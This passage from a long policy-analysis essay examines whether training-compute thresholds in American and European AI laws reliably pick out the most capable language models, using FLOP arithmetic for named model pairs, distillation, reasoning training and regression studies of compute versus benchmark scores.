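If the developers' efficiencies differ, the ranking can fail. The model with less compute comes out ahead when its developer's advantage in efficiency is greater than its disadvantage in compute:

A_small / A_large > C_large / C_small

Suppose one developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP at an efficiency of 1, for an effective compute of 3 × 10^26. Another uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP at an efficiency of 5, for an effective compute of 4 × 10^26. The first run uses 3.75 times as much compute, but the second is five times as efficient, so it produces the better model. Under the American state laws, only the weaker model would be a frontier model.

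Both models would be above the European threshold. To match the largest run with a model trained just below a threshold, a developer must be more efficient by at least the ratio of the largest run's compute to the threshold. If the largest run uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer three times as efficient could keep a leading model below the American threshold, but would have to be thirty times as efficient to keep it below the European one. Heim and Koessler mention the option of keeping the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run as the field advances. This would still cover leading models whose developers were up to ten times as efficient, though it would also cover more models than a threshold set close to the leader.

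Pistillo and colleagues discuss a proposal to write effective compute into the law by fixing a base year, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A statute might then refer to 10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency. If efficiency had risen fivefold since 2023, a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would reach that threshold. But A is hard to measure. Somebody has to choose a test on which to compare old and new methods, different tests give different answers, and the developer learns the score only after training. Although companies can use effective compute for their own safety policies, Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators not use it for now, which leaves regulators counting C.

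### Whether a lead in compute stays worth having

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) challenges the performance effect more directly. It argues that, because compute brings diminishing returns, even a company whose compute grows exponentially faster than everyone else's will end up with models only slightly more capable than "meek" models, which are trained on a limited budget.

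*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, qualifies this. It compares a developer whose budget stays fixed with one whose budget keeps growing. Better chips and algorithms multiply the first developer's effective compute by a constant factor each year. The second gets the same improvements and also spends more, so its factor is larger. The gap between them eventually closes on any performance measure with a maximum, because both approach that maximum. If the measure has no maximum, the gap generally persists unless the measure grows very slowly, more slowly than log log C, where C is effective compute.

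The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion even for a single task. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times the compute. Suppose a leader with that advantage fails on 5 percent of tasks while a follower fails on 10 percent, and some years later the figures are 1 and 2 percent. The gap has shrunk from five percentage points to one, but the leader still fails half as often. Whether the remaining gap matters depends on the task. If a task has a hundred steps and every one must succeed, a model that fails on 1 percent of steps completes it about 37 percent of the time, and one that fails on 2 percent completes it only about 13 percent of the time. A long cyberattack might resemble this kind of task, whereas answering a single chemistry question would not.

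A filter can still be useful despite this kind of convergence, because a regulator who wants warning cares more about who reaches an ability first than about the size of the gap afterwards. Suppose a leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year and a follower's threefold, from the same start. An ability that needs a thousand times the starting compute takes the leader 3 years and the follower about 6.3. One that needs ten thousand times as much takes 4 years and about 8.4. In this simple model, the follower's delay grows from 3.3 years to 4.4, even if the two developers' scores are converging. Real delays are shorter, since followers also raise their budgets and learn from the leaders' models. Cheaper models with published parameters have often matched expensive proprietary ones in less than a year, according to Fogelson and colleagues, so a government that relies on the filter for warning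 may not get much time.

### What the defenders concede

Defenders don't claim that compute thresholds suit every problem. Transformer says the thresholds are poorly suited to problems such as racial bias and sexual images made without consent. Heim and Koessler would apply copyright and privacy rules to general-purpose models of every size, and they think most requirements in a full system of AI regulation should not depend on compute.

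Heim and Koessler also concede that the method could stop working, because compute is useful only while scaling laws hold. In 2024 they foresaw that pre-training might come to matter less, but they expected any such change to be gradual. They thought that improvements after pre-training would make models more capable generally, but would rarely let one overtake another with far more pre-training. The growth of reasoning training since then challenges that view but doesn't refute it. If all the leading developers add reasoning training and gain about as much from it, the gain is part of the A they share and their ranking doesn't change.

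Transformer, writing soon after OpenAI released o1, accepted that compute thresholds might increasingly miss dangerous models. It suggested counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or even inference, or extending the law to any model as capable as those above the threshold. It called this last idea "a bit of a fudge". The idea also brings back the problem the threshold was meant to solve, because someone has to test the models below it to find out which ones qualify.

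This defence depends on the assumption that, at any one time, developers differ less in efficiency than in compute. Pilz and colleagues start by assuming equal efficiency, then argue that the real differences favour the biggest spenders. The evidence so far is mixed. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimate in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* that some developers of smaller models are up to 61 times as efficient as others, but they attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute.

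## When smaller models beat larger ones

Much of the critics' evidence comes from pairs of models in which the one with fewer parameters scores higher. A model with fewer parameters was not necessarily trained with less compute, so each pair has to be compared by training FLOP before it can count as evidence for or against the thresholds. The best-known pairs involve models from 2022 to 2024, all now far behind the leading models.

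### The pairs, counted in FLOP

Hooker names two very large open models that much smaller ones outperform. One is BLOOM, built by an international research collaboration. The model's technical paper, *BLOOM* (2022), gives 176 billion parameters and 366 billion training tokens, so

6 × (176 × 10^9) × (366 × 10^9) ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

Hooker compares BLOOM with Aya 23 8B, which has 4.5 percent as many parameters and outperforms it. A model with 8 billion parameters matches BLOOM's training compute after about 8 trillion tokens, so Aya's win is evidence against ranking by compute only if Aya was trained on fewer tokens. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in April 2024, is easier to rank. Meta trained it on up to 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. It is as small as Aya but took nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM, so a ranking by compute would correctly put it ahead of BLOOM.

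The figure for Llama is slightly uncertain because developers often give only approximate token counts for their smaller models (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling with Collapse*). If Llama 3 8B was trained on only half of the 15 trillion tokens, its training compute would be just below BLOOM's.

Parameter counts have since become an even worse guide to compute. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper about multilingual training data, applies the same formula to recent small models. Qwen3-1.7B, which the Chinese company Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, took 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. BLOOM took about as much compute, though it has a hundred times as many parameters.

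Hooker's other large model, Falcon 180B, gives a different result. Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023), in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, report training it on 3.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. They also report a total of 43,500 petaflop-days, which is almost the same amount (a petaflop-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day). Llama 3 8B used about a fifth of that compute. If Llama 3 8B is the better model, ranking the two by FLOP puts them in the wrong order.

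Hooker writes that Llama 3 8B "easily" outperforms Falcon, but this probably depends on the test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects, the base version of Llama 3 8B scored 66.6 percent and the older Llama 2 70B scored 69.7 percent, according to Meta's figures on Microsoft's catalogue page *Meta-Llama-3-8B*. Almazrouei and colleagues describe Falcon 180B as an improvement on Llama 2, so it would probably beat Llama 3 8B on MMLU. Llama 3 8B may well be better at code and mathematics, which made up about 40 percent of its training text, while Falcon's training text came mostly from the web.

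Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 1.8 trillion tokens, using 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP, only about 5 percent more than Llama 3 8B. The older, larger model scored three points higher on MMLU.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a stronger case for the critics. It is a mixture of experts with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

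Llama 3.1 405B came out five months before DeepSeek-V3 and used more than eleven times as much training compute. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 matched or beat it on most measures. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, so it is smaller than Llama only by active parameters, but its training compute is below the European threshold and Llama's is above it.

Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B in June 2024 and reported training it on 9 trillion tokens, or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta released Llama 3.1 70B in July, having trained it with about a third as much compute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, reports higher scores for the Llama model on nine of the ten tests that have results for both, although two of Nemotron's scores come from different test conditions.

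Bergsma and colleagues tested many open models on the same seven sets of short questions, mostly about everyday situations and elementary science. Google's Gemma 3 1B, released in 2025, averaged 60.0 percent and beat Cerebras-GPT 6.7B, a 2023 model that averaged 56.0 percent, but Gemma had used more training compute. Gemma 3 12B, also from 2025, averaged 77.0 percent and narrowly lost to Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model that averaged 77.4 percent with half the compute.

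| Higher score | FLOP | Lower score | FLOP | Winner's compute ÷ loser's | Winner's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | BLOOM 176B | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 | 21 months later |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | Falcon 180B (on Hooker's account) | 3.8 × 10^24 | 0.19 | 7 months later |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | 0.34 | 1 month later |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.09 | 5 months later |
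| Gemma 3 1B | 1.2 × 10^22 | Cerebras-GPT 6.7B | 5.3 × 10^21 | 2.2 | 2 years later |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 × 10^23 | Gemma 3 12B | 8.8 × 10^23 | 0.5 | 9 months earlier |

Nobody outside OpenAI can do this arithmetic for a pair such as GPT-5 and GPT-4.5, because the company publishes neither parameter nor token counts.

### Training a small model for longer

Developers train small models on so much text because small models are cheaper to run. BLOOM needs 22 times as many operations to generate a token as Llama 3 8B does. A company that expects heavy use can save money overall by spending more on training.

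If the aim is the lowest loss for a given training budget, the usual rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. BLOOM had 2. The research behind the rule appeared while BLOOM was in training, and its developers responded by adding 25 billion tokens of repeated text, which was far too little to make up the difference. Putting D = 20P into the formula gives C = 120P², so the best use of BLOOM's budget would have been a model with

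P = √(3.9 × 10^23 / 120) ≈ 57 billion parameters

and about 1.1 trillion tokens. BLOOM was weak partly because its developers divided their compute badly, which a FLOP total can't show.

Llama 3 8B was trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. Meta estimated that the compute-optimal amount for a model of that size was about 200 billion tokens, but used up to 75 times as many because the model kept improving. Meta also said a larger model could reach the same performance with less training compute, which fits the result for Llama 2 70B.

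Bergsma and colleagues estimate how much extra compute it takes to make a model smaller without making it worse. A model trained on 234 tokens per parameter reaches the same loss as one trained on 20, with 62 percent fewer parameters, but takes 67 percent more FLOP to train. For example, a developer could replace a 10-billion-parameter model trained with 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP with a 3.8-billion-parameter model trained with 2.0 × 10^22. Doubling the compute again would remove only about another 11 percent of the parameters.

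This method uses more training compute to make a model smaller, so developers can't use it to get around a compute threshold. It at least partly explains the wins over BLOOM and Cerebras-GPT, but it makes the win over Falcon harder to explain, because Llama 3 8B used its compute inefficiently by design. Its data and methods must have been good enough to make up for that as well.

### Distillation and the teacher's compute

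In ordinary pre-training, a model learns only which token came next. Suppose the text reads "She poured the" and the next word is "coffee". The training step raises the model's probability for "coffee" and lowers the rest, even though "tea" would have been almost as good.

Distillation uses more of the available information:

1. The developer trains a large teacher in the ordinary way.
2. The teacher reads the student's training text and produces a probability for every possible next token, perhaps 40 percent for "tea", 30 for "coffee" and 15 for "water".
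3. The student reads the same text, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.

The loss for one token changes from −log q(actual token) to

−Σ p(v) log q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The student now learns from each token which alternatives were plausible and how plausible they were. With a good teacher, this can add more ability per student FLOP than ordinary pre-training would. In another version, the teacher writes new text and the student trains on it.

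The saving can look enormous. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the compute. But DistilBERT couldn't have existed without BERT. Adding the teacher's training brings the total to at least 103 percent of BERT's compute, for a slightly worse model. Epoch AI's more recent example is Llama 4, whose small and medium models Meta distilled from a larger one called Behemoth. (Strictly, the medium model, Maverick, was a case of codistillation, where teacher and student train together.)

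Epoch AI lists three sources of compute in distillation: the student's training, the teacher's training, and the teacher's work in producing outputs for the student. Gemma 3 4B shows how much the choice matters. The figures in Bergsma and colleagues imply that its teacher was the size of Gemma 3 27B. On that assumption, the formula gives:

| Compute for Gemma 3 4B | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
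| Student's training | 6 × 4.3 billion × 4 trillion | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| Teacher's outputs | 2 × 27 billion × 4 trillion | 2.2 × 10^23 |
| Teacher's training | 6 × 27 billion × 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| All three | | 2.6 × 10^24 |

The full total is about 25 times the student's own compute. Bergsma and colleagues get higher figures, 1.7 × 10^23 for the student alone and 4.6 × 10^24 for the full total. They include some operations that the formula leaves out, and they add the same amount for the teacher's outputs to every Gemma 3 student, however much text it was trained on.

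Whether to count the teacher's compute along with the student's depends on the purpose. An estimate of the compute needed to create an ability from nothing should include the teacher's. But Google trained several Gemma 3 students, and adding all of one teacher's compute to each of them would count the same operations several times. Someone who already has access to a teacher needs only the student's compute and the teacher's outputs.

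Distillation may also save less compute than the DistilBERT example suggests. Bergsma and colleagues trained the Celerity models without a teacher. For a given amount of compute, Celerity did about as well as the distilled Gemma models when the researchers counted only the students' compute, and better when they also counted the compute used to produce the teacher's outputs. The comparison with larger Gemma models is less certain because it extends a curve beyond the largest Celerity model.

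Meta used its 405B model to improve the smaller Llama 3.1 models after pre-training, a form of teaching that probably contributed to the 70B model's win over Nemotron. Adding the 405B model's training compute to the 70B model's gives a total of about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice Nemotron's. By that count, the higher-scoring model is again the one that used more compute.

If a student model inherits an ability, its teacher had that ability first, so a compute threshold that covered the teacher gave regulators some warning. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's briefing by Harned, describes how this could fail in Europe. A company could train a teacher above 10^25 FLOP, never offer it in the European Union, and sell only a student that falls below the threshold. Harned adds that this workaround might fail, because the AI Act doesn't rely on compute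 alone.

### Reasoning training and the missing compute

Distillation is one example of a wider problem with using total training compute as a proxy for capability. According to Epoch AI, the total was a reasonable proxy when lawmakers drafted the AI Act because pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of it. Epoch AI describes three ways that has changed.

First, a FLOP adds more ability at some stages of training than at others. Besides o1, Epoch AI's example is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by training the base version of V3 with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Over 8,000 steps, its score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from about 10 percent to 71 percent. Epoch AI estimates that this training used a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training, which would bring the total to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, still only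 about a tenth of what Llama 3.1 405B used. Two models released at the same time can therefore differ greatly in ability if only one has had reasoning training, and a one-fifth increase in compute barely reflects that difference.

Second, a model's official compute total leaves out some of the compute that improves it. OpenAI's researchers credited much of their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to reward models and a "universal verifier", which checks answers. Kimi K2's developers used models to generate practice environments, including the tools, tasks and marking criteria. Two models could therefore have the same official total even if one had far more of this support.

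Third, people add to a model's abilities after training, for instance with the tools in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Harned describes a system that combined six openly available models by passing each one's answers to others as additional input. Together, these smaller models beat the larger GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of how well a model follows instructions. It isn't obvious how much training compute to count for the combination. Adding up the compute for all six would treat their training as one project, while counting only the largest amount would ignore the other five models.

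Epoch AI still expects the most advanced abilities to appear where developers use the most compute. It also points out that if better pre-training were the only change, lawmakers could update the threshold from time to time. But a new threshold would still count only part of the work, which is a bigger problem if that part keeps shrinking.

### Tests that favour one side

A small model can also beat a larger one on a benchmark because it was trained on questions like those on the test. Meta tried adding the training questions from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, near the end of pre-training. The 8B model's scores improved by 24 percent on GSM8K and 6.4 percent on MATH, while the 405B model's scores hardly improved. Meta left such questions out of the training data for its released models, but Bergsma and colleagues write that most developers now include training material from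 benchmarks. This practice can close much of the gap between small and large models on a well-known test without closing it on other tasks.

When two models are trained with similar amounts of compute, which one looks better can depend on the test. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were released within about a month of each other in 2024, and Gemma was trained with about 60 percent as much compute as Llama. In Meta's comparison, Gemma scored higher on MMLU (72.3 to 69.4) and on a set of science questions, so someone who looked only at MMLU could conclude that the model with less compute was better. Llama scored higher on the other eight tests that had scores for both models, including a programming test (72.6 to 54.3).

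Gemma 2 9B's win over Gemma 3 12B is also weak evidence. The margin is under half a percentage point, and the questions are short and in English. Google designed Gemma 3 to handle images and many more languages, so some of its additional compute went to abilities that these tests don't measure.

### Which wins count against a ranking

Some smaller models may beat larger ones only because they are newer and benefit from general progress in efficiency. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite a two- to sixfold gain in efficiency per year, so m months of progress cut the compute needed to reach the same performance by a factor between 2^(m/12) and 6^(m/12). If a newer model beats an older one with even less compute than this predicts, the rest of the difference needs another explanation.

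| Newer model and older rival | Factor by which the newer model used less compute | Factor expected from general progress | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and Falcon 180B | 5.3 | 1.5 to 2.8 | 1.8 to 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5 | 1.3 to 2.1 | 5.5 to 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Nemotron-4 340B | 2.9 | 1.1 to 1.2 | 2.5 to 2.7 |

Celerity matched BTLM, a small model from 2023, with 75 percent fewer FLOP about two years later. Progress alone can explain this result, because even at the slow end of the range, progress would bring a fourfold gain in two years. Such a case is evidence only against a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of ability. The same is mostly true of the Falcon result. The Falcon team began training its models in December 2022, so its methods were older than the release date suggests, which could account for much of the remaining gap.

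The wins over BLOOM and Cerebras-GPT count against neither use of compute, because the winners used more of it.

DeepSeek-V3 is the clearest evidence against ranking by FLOP. Five months of general progress can't explain an elevenfold difference in training compute. Meta's conservative design explains part of it. Meta chose a dense model, in which every parameter works on every token, because it thought a mixture of experts would be less stable in training, and it kept post-training simple for similar reasons. DeepSeek accepted more complexity and got much more performance per FLOP. Even a threshold at a tenth of Llama's training compute, the kind of margin that Heim and Koessler discuss, would have narrowly missed V3.

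The Nemotron result also counts against ranking models by their own training compute alone. The order is correct if the better model's total includes the compute used to train the model that helped train it. Official totals generally leave that compute out, so a regulator would still have ranked this pair in the wrong order.

Compute predicts which model is more capable much better when the same developer trains the models with similar methods. On 15 of the 16 tests in Meta's paper, Llama 3.1 405B beat the 70B model, which beat the 8B. The exception was a test of finding several facts hidden in a long text, where all three scored above 97 percent. These results are what one would expect if upsets, where a smaller model beats a larger one, come mainly from differences in efficiency between developers. People cite upsets because they are surprising, so a list of them can't show how often ranking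 models by compute puts them in the wrong order.

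## How much of the difference between models compute explains

Studies of how well compute predicts performance across large samples of models seem to contradict each other because the share it explains depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Within one family of models from the same developer, training compute accounts for more than 90 percent of the variation in general ability. Across 809 models from many developers, it accounts for 32 percent of the variation in scores. Defenders of compute thresholds can accurately cite the first figure, and critics the second.

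### One relationship, two percentages

R² is the share of the variation in models' scores that compute explains. To calculate it, a researcher measures how far each model's score is from the average, squares these distances and adds them up. She then predicts each score from compute alone, squares the errors and adds them up. If the second total is a quarter of the first, compute explains 75 percent of the variation. A model's residual is the part of its score that compute doesn't account for.

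Suppose, with invented numbers, that ability rises by one unit whenever compute grows tenfold, and that models trained with the same compute differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.5 units. If a sample is spread evenly over k factors of ten, then

R² = (k² / 12) / (k² / 12 + 0.5²)

Compute explains 3 / 3.25, or about 92 percent, of the variance in ability when the sample spans six factors of ten in compute, and 0.083 / 0.333, or 25 percent, when it spans one. The second share is lower only because the models in that sample differ less in compute. In both samples, ten times the compute raises ability by the same amount, and the scatter around the line is the same.

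For comparing two particular models, the chance that the one with more compute is better is more useful than R². The difference between two residuals has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71. Under the same invented assumptions, the model with more compute is therefore better in 92 percent of comparisons if it has ten times as much, 75 percent if it has three times as much, and 66 percent if it has twice as much. Unlike R², these chances don't change when many very small models are added to the sample.

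Narrow ranges do hide trends in practice. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compares two earlier experiments that trained small language models and gave them some of the same tests. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one experiment's models showed no trend, but only because their losses covered too small a range. A trend appeared in the other experiment, which covered a wider range. Epoch AI similarly warns that correlations between benchmarks depend on the range of models tested, because general ability is so closely correlated with training compute and release date.

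### Within a family and across families

The figure of more than 90 percent comes from a 2024 paper by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected scores for 77 open models in 21 families on eight benchmarks, which covered subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics and programming. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained by much the same method. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others, so a single weighted average captured nearly 80 percent of the variation across the eight. Within each family, this measure of general ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training FLOP, with an R² above 0.9.

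A close fit between compute and performance within one model family is less impressive than it sounds. Ruan and colleagues say that developers usually train open models at only three to five scales, too few for reliable predictions, and a straight line often fits so few points well. Algorithmic efficiency also hardly varies within a family. Regulators have to compare models from different developers, and compute was a much worse predictor there. Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted how 30 larger ones would do at tasks such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Predictions from training FLOP had much larger errors than predictions from the models' scores on other benchmarks. They write that this is likely because training FLOP isn't comparable across families.

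Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a larger and newer sample of 179 models, with 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single capability score for each model. It assumes that

score = σ(a × (M − D))

where M is the model's ability, D the benchmark's difficulty, a the steepness of the benchmark's curve, and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Most models have taken only some of the tests, but the overlaps are enough to put all of them on one scale.

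This calculation doesn't use compute, so it doesn't assume any relationship between compute and ability. Ability appeared to rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, although Ho and colleagues give no R² for the fit. They also estimated the slope within three generations of Llama, using four models from each. They estimated that ten times the compute added about 0.41 units of ability in the first generation, 0.46 in Llama 2 and 0.28 in Llama 3.1. For scale, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 1.05 units apart. They are suspicious of the low figure for Llama 3.1 but found no strong reason to exclude it.

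On the same scale, the ten most capable models in late 2025 lay within about 0.2 units of each other. At the average slope, a little over three times as much compute would produce a gap of that size. Small differences in method could easily reorder models that close together, so a low correlation between compute and capability among these ten is very weak evidence about whether compute separates them from less capable ones.

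### Separating compute from date and developer

Leading models use more compute each year and also benefit from another year of better methods, so the two effects are easy to confuse. An informal forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, plots the length of tasks that models can complete against Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute. The task lengths come from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task takes humans if a model can complete it half of the time. Ten times the compute was associated with tasks about five times as long, with an R² of 0.73. Release date correlated with task length even better, and the post could not separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. One commenter attributed this to the sample containing only frontier models, and thought that compute would correlate much better with task length if the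 sample included well-designed models of all sizes.

Mertens and colleagues had enough models to attempt the separation. Their 809 models came out between October 2022 and March 2025, and the outcome is the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They fitted

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β log₁₀ C + period + developer + residual

where y is the score, corrected for lucky guesses, and C is training compute. The expression on the left, called the log-odds, stretches the top and bottom of the scale, where each extra percentage point is harder to gain. They estimate β at 0.79, which means that a model scoring 50 percent would score about 69 percent with ten times the compute.

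Compute, release date and developer are correlated, so the share of variation attributed to each depends on the order in which a researcher adds them to the equation. Mertens and colleagues average over all possible orders, a method called Shapley decomposition. They find that compute explains 32 percent of the variation, the developer 14 percent and the release period about 7 percent. The remaining 47 percent comes from differences between individual models that these factors don't predict.

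The way Mertens and colleagues assembled their sample probably makes the residual look larger. Most of the models come from a public leaderboard, where many entries are versions that other people fine-tuned from the same base model. In total, 770 of the leaderboard entries come from only 211 base models. Token counts for the fine-tuning were rarely available, so Mertens and colleagues generally gave each version the compute of its base, and compute can't explain differences between versions that have the same recorded compute. A compute threshold mostly concerns the companies that train the base models, and when Mertens and colleagues looked only at models from ten major developers, compute's share rose to 45 percent.

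| Sample | Models | Gain in log-odds from ten times the compute | Variation left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.79 | 47% |
| Ten major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 36% |
| Major developers, half with less compute | 61 | 1.10 | 32% |
| Major developers, half with more compute | 61 | 0.47 | 39% |

The last row should worry defenders of thresholds more than the 32 percent does, because thresholds apply to the largest models. Among them, ten times the compute would take a model from 50 percent to about 61 percent, compared with about 75 percent among the smaller ones. Part of the difference may be an artefact, because outsiders have had to estimate the compute of many of the largest models, and random errors in those estimates flatten the fitted line. A regulator who gets accurate totals from developers should find a steeper line. But extra compute may also improve scores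 less among the largest models, at least on this test, and 61 models are too few to be sure.

Release period also explains only a small share of the difference between models, but the sample covers just two and a half years, which leaves little time for release dates to matter. Even so, shared progress cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods, or roughly 3.5 a year. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a factor of six a year, though the three Llama generations they studied give estimates from one to fifty.

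### The 80 to 90 percent at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues' best-known figure is that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. This is a share of individual models' scores, not of the variation between models. They took the highest-scoring model at each end of their period, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and divided its score among the terms of the equation. Compute accounted for 77 percent of Llama's score and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's.

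The difference between the two models is easier to interpret. GPT-4.5 scored 2.5 higher in log-odds. In the equation, compute adds 2.9, shared progress adds 0.7 and the developer adds 0.3. A further 1.3 is subtracted because GPT-4.5 did worse than these three terms predict. By these estimates, the contribution from compute alone is larger than the whole improvement.

But the calculation puts GPT-4.5's training compute at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which is only an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates, DeepSeek-V3 became the top model at the end of the period. Scaling was still the largest factor, contributing 1.5 in log-odds.

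Even that is probably too high. Mertens and colleagues put V3's compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, apparently because they counted all of its parameters. Counting only the active ones gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With the same slope, compute's contribution falls from 1.5 to about 0.5, roughly a quarter of the rise in log-odds from Llama 2 70B's score to V3's. The same error may partly explain why they rank DeepSeek as the least efficient of the ten major developers, even though V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B. Their conclusion that scale drives the frontier may well be right, but the percentage attached to it depends on a few compute figures that are either guesses or too high.

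### How often more compute wins

The same data can replace the invented win rates with measured ones. Among models from the major developers, one at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th percentile to perform equally well, after adjusting for developer and period. If the residuals are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 0.63 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.5 in the invented example. Comparing models from different developers adds the variation in the developers' average efficiencies. The ten estimated averages have a standard deviation of about 0.46, which brings the combined figure to 0.78. On Level 5 of the MATH test, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles was 186-fold even after adjusting for developer, which implies a standard deviation of 0.89.

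| Lead in compute | Invented example | Same developer, MMLU-Pro | Different developers, MMLU-Pro | Same developer, MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 66% | 63% | 61% | 59% |
| 3 times | 75% | 70% | 67% | 65% |
| 10 times | 92% | 87% | 82% | 79% |
| 100 times | over 99% | 99% | 96% | 94% |

Each percentage is the approximate chance that, of two models released in the same period, the one with more compute scores higher. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are especially uncertain, and errors in them exaggerate the differences between developers. On the other hand, the calculation uses the slope for all 809 models. If the slope among the largest models is only 0.47, and their scores scatter as widely as those of the full set, then a model with ten times the compute of another from the same developer scores higher about 75 percent of the time, instead of 87.

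A model trained with a hundred times more compute than another is almost certainly the better one, but a regulator can infer little from a twofold difference. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 would fall just above the line and a rival company's model trained with 9 × 10^25 just below it. The first would be the better model about 53 percent of the time.

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute, in case the developer has understated it. The size of the residual also limits this check. Its standard deviation of 0.63 corresponds to a factor of about 4.3 in compute. A company that declared a third of its true compute would therefore look like a moderately efficient developer, and regulators could not detect the understatement from its scores.

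### From loss to a single test

Researchers also get different answers because they predict different things. In their chapter on compute as a proxy for capability, Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates strongly with loss, based on Epoch AI's data for 231 language models. They describe its correlation with average performance across many tasks as weak but good enough to predict benchmark results, citing a 2024 study by Owen. They say compute does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks. They give no coefficients for these correlations, so it is hard to say whether their "weakly" conflicts with Epoch AI's "strongly" for general ability.

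Scores on a single test can differ widely from what compute would predict. Models once needed around 34 billion parameters to score 80 percent on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. By fine-tuning on good synthetic data, researchers raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45 to 68 percent while adding only about 2 percent to its training compute. Small models still seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones. Erben and colleagues conclude that compute is an imperfect proxy but the best one available before a model is deployed.

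Scores on individual tests are harder to predict from compute partly because of how the tests turn a model's probabilities into a score. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) breaks multiple-choice scoring into three stages: the probability a model gives the correct answer out of everything it could write, the probability it gives that answer among the listed choices, and whether it picks that answer. The correlation with compute weakens at each stage. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 20 percent and the most likely wrong choice 19 percent, while a larger model gives them 30 and 31 percent. The larger model gets the question wrong and the small one gets it right, even though the larger model gives the correct answer a higher probability.

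Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28 it was noisy, showed no trend, fell as models improved, rose and fell again, or jumped suddenly. This supports Hooker's point about predicting particular abilities, but it is weaker evidence against ranking models by compute. Lourie and colleagues were predicting scores from loss, not from FLOP, and the experiments used models far smaller than those the laws cover. They also classed tasks with sudden jumps in performance as irregular, although larger models still do better at those tasks.

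Averages over many tests are more reliable because quirks of this kind partly cancel out, but they hide what each developer is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, than their overall ability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which tests models on images as well as text. Two models with the same compute and the same ECI could therefore differ substantially in the specific ability a regulator cares about.

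### What the samples leave out

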